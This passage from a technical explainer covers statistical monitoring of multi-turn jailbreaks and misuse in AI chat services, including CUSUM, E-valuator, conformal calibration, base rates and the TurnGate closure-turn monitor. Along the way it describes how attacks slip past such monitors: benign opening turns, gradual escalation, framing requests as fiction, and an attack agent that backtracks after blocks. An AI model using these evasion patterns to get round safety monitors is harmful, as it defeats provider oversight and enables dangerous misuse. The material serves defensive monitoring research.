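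The provider also doesn't know in advance how long a conversation will last. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) deal with this in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* by raising the threshold with each turn. One version of their threshold at turn n is ln(1.64 × n²/α). For α = 0.1%, it is 7.4 at the first turn, 10.6 at the fifth and 13.4 at the twentieth, and the total false alarm probability stays below 0.1% however long the conversation lasts. The rising threshold makes detection slower late in the conversation. They prove that some slowdown is unavoidable, because the delay of any rule with a fixed limit on false alarms must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the conversation's length.

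Their measure of delay is also more useful for conversations than an average. It is the number of turns within which the monitor catches a change with a chosen probability, say 90%, wherever the change falls. An average can hide complete failure on fast attacks. With its threshold at 9.68, the 80% classifier has an average delay of about five turns, but if W is at zero when the change comes, the alarm takes at least four flags, so an attacker who gets everything within three turns of the change will not set it off. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* notes more generally that the classical criteria may be inappropriate when a change is short-lived and a late alarm is worth little.

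### Does misuse begin partway through?

CUSUM needs a higher threshold than the one-sided test, so it is the better choice only if innocent turns tend to come before harmful ones. With the 80% classifier, a twenty-turn conversation and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the one-sided test is faster if the user is malicious from the first turn, taking about 3.6 turns against CUSUM's 5.1. If the user turns malicious after ten innocent turns, CUSUM still needs about five turns from the change, but the one-sided test needs about twelve, so the conversation will probably end before it raises an alarm. The two tests are equally fast when about two innocent turns come first. CUSUM's reset helps more when the classifier is more accurate, because each innocent turn then lowers the one-sided test's score further.

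Some published attacks change partway through the conversation, and others are malicious from the start. When a user keeps rephrasing a refused request, as in some of Hu and colleagues' conversations, a classifier that recognises the request should give a signal from the first turn to the last. These conversations have no change to detect, so a plain hypothesis test suits them better than CUSUM. Corll (2026) argues in *Peak + Accumulation* that persistence is the main signal in multi-turn attacks in general. Corll bases this on an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that multi-turn jailbreaks succeed about as often as repeated attempts at a single-turn attack. But two attacks with the same success rate may produce quite different classifier scores.

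We can't tell from Corll's data how common each pattern is, because Corll chose how many conversations of each type to include. No public collection of multi-turn prompt injections (messages that try to override a model's instructions) existed, so Corll assembled 579 attack conversations from a stock of adversarial sentences. In 100 of them the attack escalates after benign opening turns, and most of the others combine or repeat suspicious phrases. The results do show that benign openings can make a detector without a reset miss attacks. Corll's formula scores each conversation partly by the share of turns containing a suspicious phrase, and it missed 15 of the 100 escalating attacks because the benign turns had diluted that share.

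CUSUM theory assumes that behaviour switches at once from one fixed pattern to another, but a user who escalates step by step may change a little at every turn. With the 30% classifier, W tends to rise only once the flag rate exceeds about 15%. Below that rate, unflagged turns lower W more than flags raise it on average, so CUSUM will usually miss the early steps of a slow escalation. Its detection delay then starts at the turn where the signal becomes strong, which may be well after the user's behaviour began to shift.

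Other attacks may contain no visible change, such as those in which the user presents the request as scholarship or fiction. Corll's phrase-matching method caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, which are deliberately worded to seem innocuous. If a classifier gives every turn of an attack the same score as a benign turn, neither test can accumulate evidence of the attack. Whether a conversation contains a change-point therefore depends on the classifier as well as the user.

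If a signal appears, it may appear early. Ma and colleagues' defence missed most X-Teaming attacks at the first turn but caught nearly all of them by the third. Part of that rise occurs because the defence carries risk forward from earlier turns, so the rise doesn't prove that the attackers changed their behaviour. If they did, they changed after one or two innocent turns, and CUSUM and the one-sided test detect such an early change about equally fast.

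A provider that expects both kinds of attack can combine the tests. Because e-processes can be averaged, the monitor can run a separate one-sided test from each possible starting turn and take a weighted average of their likelihood ratios, counting tests that haven't started yet as 1. Suppose the first turn gets half the weight and turns 2 to 20 share the rest equally. An alarm at 1,000 then keeps the false alarm rate at or below 0.1% for a conversation of any length. If a user is malicious from the start, the combined test accumulates at most 0.69 less evidence than the one-sided test, or about a third of a turn's worth with the 80% classifier. If a user changes later, it accumulates at most 3.6 less than a test that started at the turn of the change, or about two turns' worth.

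## How can a classifier's scores be turned into statistical evidence?

The one-sided test and CUSUM both need log-likelihood ratios. In the examples so far, these came from known flag rates. But most real classifiers give a risk score between 0 and 1, so the provider has to use labelled conversations to work out how much evidence each score represents.

### From a probability to a likelihood ratio

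Bayes' rule gives the odds that a user is malicious after the classifier has read the text (the posterior odds). They equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so

likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

Suppose half the conversations in the classifier's training data were malicious, so the prior odds are 1. A score of 0.9 means posterior odds of 9 to 1, and dividing these by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior must come from the training data. If one user in a thousand is malicious in live traffic and the provider divided by those odds instead, the same score would give a ratio of almost 9,000, which would exceed an alarm threshold of 1,000 on its own.

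The conversion also assumes that the score is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 90% of the conversations with a score of 0.9 are malicious. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident and were poorly calibrated under jailbreak attacks. Overconfidence is especially harmful in a sequential test because the errors add up. If a turn-level classifier gives a score of 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.91, the turn adds 4.6 to the sum instead of 2.3. Two such turns bring the sum to 9.2, past a threshold of 6.91, although the evidence is only about 100 to 1.

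Forensic scientists face the same problem when they compare voices or writing styles. They usually solve it with logistic regression, which sets the log-likelihood ratio to a + b × score, with a and b fitted to labelled examples. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that the calculation must treat the two classes as equally common, since otherwise the result would include the prior. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) found the method appropriate in simulations where the true ratios were known. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) found that a well-trained, well-calibrated classifier came very close to the exact ratio. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that gave every conversation a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the training data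 above, but its likelihood ratio would always be 1.

### Counting the same words repeatedly

A monitor can add up evidence from a turn-level classifier if the turns are independent, but a conversation-level score already includes the evidence from earlier turns. If that score is a calibrated probability given the whole history, its log-odds minus the prior log-odds equal the accumulated evidence, and the monitor only has to compare this number with the threshold.

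Suppose the prior odds are again 1, and a user asks how a burglar would open a window lock quietly. A malicious user is four times as likely as a benign one to send this message. The second message asks for a shorter answer, which both are equally likely to do. In the third, the user pastes a page of a detective story, which a malicious user is half as likely as a benign one to do.

| Turn | Likelihood ratio of the new message | Conversation-level score | Correct evidence so far | Evidence if log-odds are summed |
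|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The sum counts the first message three times, so the supposed evidence doubles at turn 3 even though the new message suggests the user is benign. If the user had instead kept sending neutral messages, the score would have stayed at 0.80 and the sum would have passed the threshold of 6.91 at turn 5. *SafeDream* sums log-odds of this kind after subtracting their average in benign conversations.

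Scores can be summed across turns only if each one measures the evidence its turn adds to that from earlier turns. With a conversation-level classifier, that new evidence is the change in log-odds since the previous turn: +1.39, 0 and −0.69 in the example. These changes add up to 0.69, the logarithm of 2. A provider can also run CUSUM on them, and W is then the current log-odds minus their lowest value so far. CUSUM may add little if the classifier's training data included attacks with innocent openings. The classifier would have learned that an innocent opening is weak evidence of good intent, so its log-odds wouldn't fall far during one.

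Some classifiers read only the last few turns, so successive scores are partly based on the same turns. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this overlap. For a classifier that reads two turns at a time, the evidence after three turns is the log-odds for turns 1 and 2, plus the log-odds for turns 2 and 3, minus the log-odds for turn 2 alone and the prior log-odds. In the example this gives ln 4 + ln 0.5 − ln 1 − 0, which is again ln 2. The formula assumes that each turn depends only on the one before it. In tests on video, a sequential test using this formula was more accurate than other early classifiers and needed fewer frames. A follow-up, *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021), also tested using the log-odds of the latest window alone. That avoids double counting, but a revealing message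 would stop counting as soon as it left the window.

Ville's inequality requires scores that are correct given the whole history, so calibration at each turn is not enough. The classifier that flags 30% of malicious turns and 5% of benign turns gives each flag a likelihood ratio of 6. If this ratio were the accumulated evidence, at most one benign conversation in six would ever reach 6. But 64% of benign conversations with twenty turns contain at least one flag, and so reach 6.

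### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, developed a method that learns the likelihood ratio from whole sequences of scores. They designed it for AI agents that carry out a task in steps while a second model, the verifier, scores each step. The null hypothesis is that the scores come from a run that will succeed, and the alternative is that they come from one that will fail. For a conversation monitor, the corresponding hypotheses would be that the scores come from a benign conversation or from a malicious one. The method works like this:

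1. Collect runs with known outcomes and split them at random into two halves.
2. For each step t, use the first half to train a separate logistic regression that takes all the scores up to step t and estimates the probability that the run will fail.
3. Turn each probability into a likelihood ratio by dividing its odds by the overall odds of failure.
4. For every successful run in the second half, record the highest ratio it reaches at any step.
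5. Choose a threshold from these maxima, and raise the alarm when a new run's ratio exceeds it.

The ratio at step t replaces the one at step t − 1, so the method doesn't count earlier scores twice. The regression can also learn how much successive scores overlap. Forensic scientists combine several scores for the same pair of documents in much the same way. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes how they give each set of scores a weight learned from labelled examples.

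The regression for step t uses only runs that last at least t steps, while the overall odds of failure come from all runs, so a run's length also counts as evidence. If attacks in a provider's data were usually longer than ordinary conversations, the ratio would tend to rise just because a conversation continued.

If the ratios were exact, the threshold could be 1/α, by Ville's inequality. E-valuator needs steps 4 and 5 because its ratios are estimates. The false alarm guarantee from these steps holds for any statistic, so a badly estimated ratio only makes the monitor worse at catching failures.

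### How many benign conversations are needed

The guarantee has two parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, a new benign conversation has at most a probability α of ever setting off the alarm. To achieve this, the calibration set must contain at least

ln δ / ln(1 − α)

benign conversations. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 299. Suppose the provider sets the threshold at the highest value that any of the 299 conversations reached. A threshold that 1% of all benign conversations exceed would have a chance of 0.99^299, or just under 5%, of staying above all 299. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is no higher than 1%.

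| Highest acceptable false alarm rate (α) | Benign conversations needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer conversations, E-valuator sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses an equivalent rule for monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations. For one benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor could not be used.

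When the set of benign conversations is the minimum size, a single conversation determines the threshold. If one of the 2,995 supposedly benign users were an attacker, the monitor might raise the alarm only for users who looked even more suspicious. A larger set makes the threshold less dependent on any one conversation. With a 1% limit, four of 1,000 benign conversations are allowed to exceed the threshold, or 83 of 10,000.

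Allowing only four false alarms in 1,000, when the limit is ten, leaves a margin for sampling error. If a provider chose a threshold that ten of the 1,000 exceeded, the true false alarm rate would be above 1% about half the time. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, warn that a setting may look good on a sample by chance, so they recommend methods that let the user limit the probability of choosing an unreliable setting.

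Sadhuka and colleagues used stricter values in their experiments. To keep the average false alarm rate below a target, they set α to nine-tenths of the target and δ to one-tenth. By the same formula, a 1% target then requires 765 benign conversations and a 0.1% target requires 10,230. These conversations are only for setting the threshold, and fitting the regressions requires more, both benign and malicious.

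### E-valuator's results on agent tasks

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three AI systems. The outcome was whether the final answer was correct, so the results concern task success and not misuse. They used a fifth of each dataset for calibration and repeated the main experiments with 50 random splits. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they obtained these results with a false alarm limit of 40%:

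| Method | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores with a fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's scores, threshold chosen as in E-valuator | 12% | 36% |

The monitor in the second row treats estimated ratios as exact. Its false alarm rate was slightly over the limit here, and it also exceeded the limit on three of the other datasets. E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six. It is harder to compare E-valuator with the method in the last row, because that method's false alarm rate was less than a third of the limit, which probably explains part of its low detection rate.

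E-valuator also tended to stop failing runs earlier. On the MATH dataset, with a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. A few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results, although the estimates were noisier with 100. A misuse monitor would need far stricter limits than 30% or 40%, and the method's advantage could differ at those limits.

Another method in the comparison calibrated the verifier's scores and stopped any run whose probability of success fell below the chosen false alarm limit. Its false alarm rate exceeded that limit on some datasets, because calibration alone does not control false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that correctly assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance would stop about half of all successful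 runs. In a chat service where one user in a thousand is malicious, a cut-off on the probability can instead require more evidence than necessary. Waiting until misuse is 99% likely requires a likelihood ratio of about 99,000, although a threshold of 1,000 would already keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1%.

### Conformal risk control

A provider can also calibrate an alarm threshold without estimating likelihoods. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general method for keeping an average error below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied it to monitors that raise the alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold, and compared these monitors with E-valuator on red-teaming dialogues and other data.

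To limit false alarms, the provider records the highest risk score in each of n benign conversations. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

(number of these conversations above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next conversation as if it were a false alarm. The proof relies on the fact that if the next benign conversation comes from the same source as the n earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 highest scores. With 99 calibration conversations and the threshold set at their highest score, the next benign conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it.

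This method therefore needs 99 benign conversations for a 1% limit and 999 for 0.1%, about a third as many as E-valuator's threshold needs with δ = 0.05. It also sets a lower threshold. With 1,000 benign conversations and a 1% limit, nine of them may exceed this threshold, while four may exceed E-valuator's.

The guarantee is weaker in return, because *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the limit applies to an average over both the calibration data and the new case. With 99 independent conversations, the true false alarm rate averages 1% over all possible calibration sets, but it is above 1% for 37% of them and above 2% for 14%. A provider that calibrates once and then monitors a million conversations a day keeps whatever false alarm rate its one calibration set produced. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they limited the share of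 tumour pixels that an image model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that has the same kind of high-probability guarantee as E-valuator but needs more data or a higher threshold. The provider can calibrate either version on harmful conversations to limit misses instead, but then the false alarm rate is no longer controlled.

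The method requires that the error it controls never increases as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition because a conversation that stays below one threshold also stays below any higher one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average error can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

A fixed threshold on the score is the same at every turn. If benign scores tend to drift upwards in long conversations, it has to be high enough for late turns and may miss early attacks. The provider can calibrate any other statistic in the same way. For CUSUM, it would record the highest value of W in each benign conversation and set h from those values. The false alarm guarantee would then hold even if the likelihood ratios were wrong.

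### What exchangeability requires

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration conversations and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of what the provider observes. The assumption applies to whole conversations, so the turns within each one can depend on each other in any way. The runs of flags that undermined Wald's error rates therefore do not violate this assumption.

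E-valuator's threshold requires the stronger assumption that the benign conversations are independent draws from the same distribution. Gao points out that exchangeability alone is not enough for this kind of high-probability guarantee. The calculation behind the figure of 299 raises 0.99 to the power of 299, which is valid only if the conversations are independent. If the 299 conversations came from thirty users who each talk about the same subject every day, they could contain little more information than thirty conversations.

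*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the independence assumption. Its method learns simple rules for flagging an agent's steps, such as a repeated action that fails, and accumulates evidence as the one-sided test does. The guarantee requires that runs be exchangeable within the successful group and within the failing group, and that leaving a single run out of the training data usually has little effect on how often the rules flag steps. In a test on 120 programming tasks, the method stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, but 22 successful runs are too few to measure it precisely.

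The classifier must also stay fixed, so a provider that retrains it has to calibrate the threshold again. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) requires any trained model to be fixed and the data to be exchangeable given the model's training data. A provider therefore can't simply reuse training conversations for calibration, because the classifier may score them differently from new ones.

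A limit on false alarms requires only the benign conversations to be exchangeable. New attack methods can make the monitor miss more attacks, but they don't invalidate the limit. The limit can become invalid if ordinary users change their behaviour, or if the monitor is calibrated on benign conversations from a public benchmark that differ from the provider's own traffic.

Gao observed such a mismatch on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in a tool's output can hijack an AI agent. The calibration data had supported a false alarm rate of at most 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the monitor wrongly flagged 18.7% of the test cases. Gao calculated that a result at least this bad would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

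## How should late alarms be weighed against false ones?

Calibration can keep a monitor within a false alarm limit, but the provider has to choose that limit. A stricter limit protects more benign users but delays alarms about attackers. The right limit depends on how rare misuse is and how much harm a late alarm allows.

### Limits per turn, per conversation and per user

A provider can state its limit on false alarms per turn, per conversation or per user per year. Suppose a typical user has 300 ten-turn conversations a year. If each benign turn sets off an alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^10 in a conversation and 1 − (1 − p)^3,000 in a year.

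| False alarms per turn | Benign conversations flagged | Benign users flagged at least once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 830 | 1.2% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.003% | 1% |

A false-alarm limit of 0.1% per conversation would still affect a quarter of these users every year. Sparing 99% of them for a year requires an average run length of about 300,000 turns. CUSUM's delay, approximated by ln γ / D, would then be about 39 turns with the classifier that flags 30% of malicious turns and between six and seven turns with the one that flags 80%.

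In practice, false alarms are not independent, because a crime novelist is likely to set off the same monitor repeatedly. If 5% of users accounted for all the false alarms, a rate of 0.1% per conversation would mean about six false alarms a year for each of them. A provider that cares about individual users should therefore measure false alarms per user directly.

### The base-rate arithmetic

Corll's scoring formula caught 90.8% of attacks in testing and wrongly flagged 1.2% of benign conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, a million conversations would include 100 malicious ones. At those rates, the formula would catch about 91 of them and flag about 12,000 benign conversations, so only one alarm in 133 would be correct. A sequential detector that catches 88.7% of attacks and wrongly flags 7.9% of benign conversations would be correct in about one alarm in 890.

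The two detectors catch nearly the same share of attacks, and almost all of the difference comes from their false alarm rates:

odds that an alarm is correct = odds of misuse × recall / false alarm rate

A detector with 90.8% recall would have to flag only one benign conversation in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be correct. If a reviewer needed five minutes per alarm, they would spend about 11 hours reading for each attack that Corll's formula found, and about 74 hours for each attack that the other detector found.

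An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. Blocking every conversation that Corll's formula flags makes sense if one completed attack does more harm than wrongly blocking 132 conversations. That is easy to accept when the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, but much harder when they want help with a fake product review.

### How common is misuse?

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an assumption, and Anthropic's published enforcement figures can't replace it. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026; its figure for the previous six months was 1.45 million. These are counts of accounts, with no total to divide them by, and they include bans for breaking the terms of service or the rules on supported regions. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000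 bans, but these numbers don't give the false alarm rate, since many wrongly banned users may never appeal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations chosen because they were notable or new, so it doesn't show how common ordinary misuse is.

Classifier results give a rough upper limit on how common one kind of misuse is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of live traffic to one Claude model, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Even if every flag was correct, it detected misuse in no more than one query in 2,000. Any attacks it missed would add to that figure.

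The true rate of misuse for biological weapons may be far lower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors used Claude for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic later had a Claude model search their roughly 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Contractors are not typical users, and the search may have missed some cases.

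A provider should therefore repeat the calculation for several rates of malicious conversations. With Corll's formula, one alarm in 14 is correct if one conversation in 1,000 is malicious, but only one alarm in about 13,000 is correct if one conversation in a million is.

### Harm that arrives at one turn

Classical change detection adds a penalty for every turn an alarm is delayed. This suits a machine that makes another defective part every minute, and some kinds of misuse, such as a user getting another scam message from the model at every turn. It fits poorly when someone is collecting instructions, because most of the harm then comes from the reply that supplies the last missing piece. An alarm just before that reply prevents almost as much harm as one three turns earlier, but an alarm just after it may prevent very little.

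Suppose one monitor always raises the alarm two turns after the user becomes malicious. Another raises it immediately in half of all attacks and after four turns in the other half. Both have an average delay of two turns. If the decisive reply comes three turns after the user becomes malicious, the first monitor can stop every attack and the second only half. If that reply comes after one turn, the first monitor can stop none and the second can still stop half.

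Instead of the average delay, Huang and Veeravalli use the delay within which a monitor catches a given share of changes, such as 90%. This only partly solves the problem, because the number of turns available to detect an attack varies with how much the model reveals.

### Stopping at the closure turn

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed the monitor TurnGate to block the model's reply at the closure turn. They define this as the turn when the conversation, including that reply, would contain enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal.

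At each turn, the system works like this:

1. The model writes a reply to the user's message, but the user doesn't see it yet.
2. TurnGate reads the earlier turns, the new message and the proposed reply.
3. It either passes the reply on to the user or replaces it with a refusal, which ends the conversation.

TurnGate checks the model's reply because the same question can get a vague answer or a detailed recipe. Two conversations with identical user messages can therefore have different closure turns. Ma and colleagues built a defence that also checks replies, but only after the user has received them, and it uses the result at the next turn. They argue that a single partly helpful reply rarely amounts to a complete safety violation. At the closure turn, however, one more reply is enough, so their check comes too late to stop it. Because TurnGate checks the reply before the user sees it, ordinary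 users can't start reading while the model is still writing.

Shen and colleagues treat the choice of when to block as a *cost-sensitive stopping problem*. The monitor should maximise its average payoff over conversations with five possible outcomes:

| Conversation | When the monitor blocks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Never | Reward for an undisturbed conversation |
| Benign | At any turn | Penalty for a false alarm |
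| Harmful | At the closure turn | Reward for a timely block |
| Harmful | Before the closure turn | Penalty, which can shrink as the block gets closer to closure |
| Harmful | After the closure turn or never | Penalty for a miss |

A classical detector is penalized more the later its alarm comes. Under this objective, all late alarms instead carry the same penalty, and an early alarm can carry a larger one the earlier it comes. Penalizing early blocks makes sense because the user may not be malicious, and the replies before closure may be useful to someone with an innocent purpose. The formula doesn't set the size of each reward and penalty, so the provider still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

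### Training TurnGate

Training requires conversations with a known closure turn. Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 16,000 dialogues, twenty for each of 400 harmful and 400 benign requests about chemistry and cybersecurity. An attack program, the CKA agent, pursued each harmful goal by asking GPT-5.2 innocent-looking questions. It abandoned lines of questioning that failed and stopped when a judge model rated the information it had gathered as sufficient. The benign dialogues use much of the same technical vocabulary for harmless purposes, so a monitor can't rely on alarming words.

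TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. The first training stage trained it to imitate the correct decision at each turn, with more weight on decisions with larger payoffs. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties. Each decision in the recorded dialogues received a payoff like those in the table, and its score also depended on payoffs at later turns. This stage made high-scoring decisions more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the first-stage model.

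### What TurnGate catches, and when

The next table shows results on dialogues from requests held out of training. "Benign passed" is the share of benign dialogues that the monitor never blocked, so the false alarm rate is 100% minus this figure. The next three columns sort the harmful dialogues by outcome. The monitor missed a dialogue if it let the closure reply through, blocked it early if it stopped an earlier reply, and blocked it on time if it stopped the closure reply.

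The timing score gives full credit for blocking on time, partial credit for blocking early, and none for a miss. For example, blocking at turn 2 when closure comes at turn 4 earns half credit. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the timing score and the share of benign dialogues let through, so it is high only if both are high.

| Monitor | Benign passed | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked on time | Timing score | Combined score |
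|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Qwen Guard | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 0.175 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 0.428 | 0.516 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked to infer the user's intention | 2.3% | 4.5% | 63.8% | 31.7% | 0.574 | 0.045 |
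| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for whole dialogues | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 0.532 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for each turn | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 0.224 | 0.361 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 0.479 | 0.610 |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 0.602 | 0.699 |

TurnGate has the best combined score, and reinforcement learning more than halved its misses with almost no change in false alarms. However, about two-thirds of the reduction in misses came from additional early blocks, and only a third from additional on-time ones. When TurnGate blocked a harmful dialogue, it was off by 1.02 turns on average. Half of those blocks were exactly on time, so the early ones came about two turns too soon.

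This table is inconclusive about Shen and colleagues' claim that a monitor needs to read the replies. GPT-5.2 missed far fewer attacks when it read only the user's messages, but it also blocked twice as many benign dialogues. The two versions were also given different tasks, since one had to judge whether the current exchange was harmful and the other whether the requests were malicious when taken together. A cleaner test would compare TurnGate with a copy trained without the replies.

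The comparison also favours TurnGate because it was trained with the same attack program that produced the test dialogues, while the first five monitors in the table were not. The table reports each monitor at only one setting, so a different threshold might have improved some of the others. The roughly 1,200 harmful test dialogues come from only about 60 harmful requests.

A false alarm rate of 16.6% would be far too high for ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious, only about one block in 2,000 would be correct. But the benign dialogues in this test are deliberately difficult, and TurnGate would presumably block a much smaller share of conversations about recipes or homework.

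TurnGate does worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When tested on chemistry, the cybersecurity version missed 41% of attacks and passed 74% of benign dialogues, while the chemistry version missed 12% and passed 97%.

Shen and colleagues also let the CKA agent attack a model protected by TurnGate. After a block, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. It achieved 26% of its goals with one round of five attempts and just under 68% with five rounds. The alternatives did worse: the attacker's success rate approached 77% after five rounds against the monitor that infers the user's intention, and with Qwen Guard it was close to the rate with no defence.

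With the same five rounds, TurnGate reduced the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories from other benchmarks. Shen and colleagues report reductions of up to 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. TurnGate made no difference for economic harm or for malware and hacking, even though half of its training data was about cybersecurity.

### Who decides which turn is the closure turn?

The closure labels in these dialogues came from two language models. The first, the attack program's judge, received the harmful goal and graded the assistant's response as a refusal, too vague to be useful, a partial success or a full success. The second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that the conversation was sufficient at the marked turn but not one turn earlier. This check makes the labels more consistent, but both models may make the same mistake about what an attacker needs.

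Closure also depends on the attacker. A trained chemist may need only one missing detail, while a beginner might fail even with the whole conversation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact turn of closure can vary with the attacker's prior knowledge and the choice of judge, and they call their labels empirical estimates. If the judge accepted partial success, closure would come earlier in some dialogues, and some of TurnGate's early blocks would count as on time.

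The judge has access to the harmful goal, but TurnGate does not. In the dataset, a dialogue that started from a benign request has no closure turn by definition, whatever the replies contain. A novelist and a burglar who had identical conversations would therefore get different labels, and a monitor with access only to the conversation could not match both. For information that is dangerous no matter who has it, a provider might prefer to check only whether the replies would enable harm, and accept that it will sometimes refuse a novelist.

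### Graded responses

TurnGate can only pass a reply or end the conversation, so every false alarm ends a harmless conversation. Shen and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as removing the dangerous details, offering a safe alternative or asking a clarifying question. *TRACE* (2026) describes a defence that scores two hypotheses about the user, chooses an action based on the scores and writes its reply to fit that action.

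A provider can set a separate threshold for each response. If it ignores the option of waiting another turn, it should act once

odds of misuse > cost of acting wrongly / harm that acting would prevent

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious and that a completed attack does as much harm as 100 wrongly withheld replies. The harms below are also assumed, and a wrongly withheld reply counts as 1. The last column follows from Ville's inequality if the likelihood ratios are correct.

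| Response | Cost if the user is benign | Likelihood ratio required | Benign conversations affected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automated check | 0.05 | 5 | 20% |
| Withhold the reply | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Human review | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Cunningham and colleagues tested the first two levels on live traffic. A *linear probe*, a classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations and needs very little compute, scored every exchange as the model wrote its reply. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which read the exchange itself. The combined score from the two classifiers exceeded the refusal threshold for only 0.05% of queries. The probe could therefore raise roughly a hundred alarms for every refusal without disturbing the other users. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the compute required.

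The probe's threshold must be low enough to miss very few attacks, because the stronger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe passes. The stronger classifier also has to make different mistakes from the probe to be useful. If both react to the same words in a novelist's murder scene, the stronger classifier will confirm the false alarm. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the stronger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the stronger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the final system, testers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

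Human review needs the highest threshold because reviewers have limited time and their decisions can have serious consequences. The Stack reported that OpenAI sends conversations to a small team of reviewers when it detects users planning to harm others, and that the company may then involve the police. Reviewers are usually too slow to judge a reply while the user waits, so the provider has to withhold the reply automatically and let the reviewer decide what happens to the account.

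## How do existing conversation-level classifiers combine evidence across turns?

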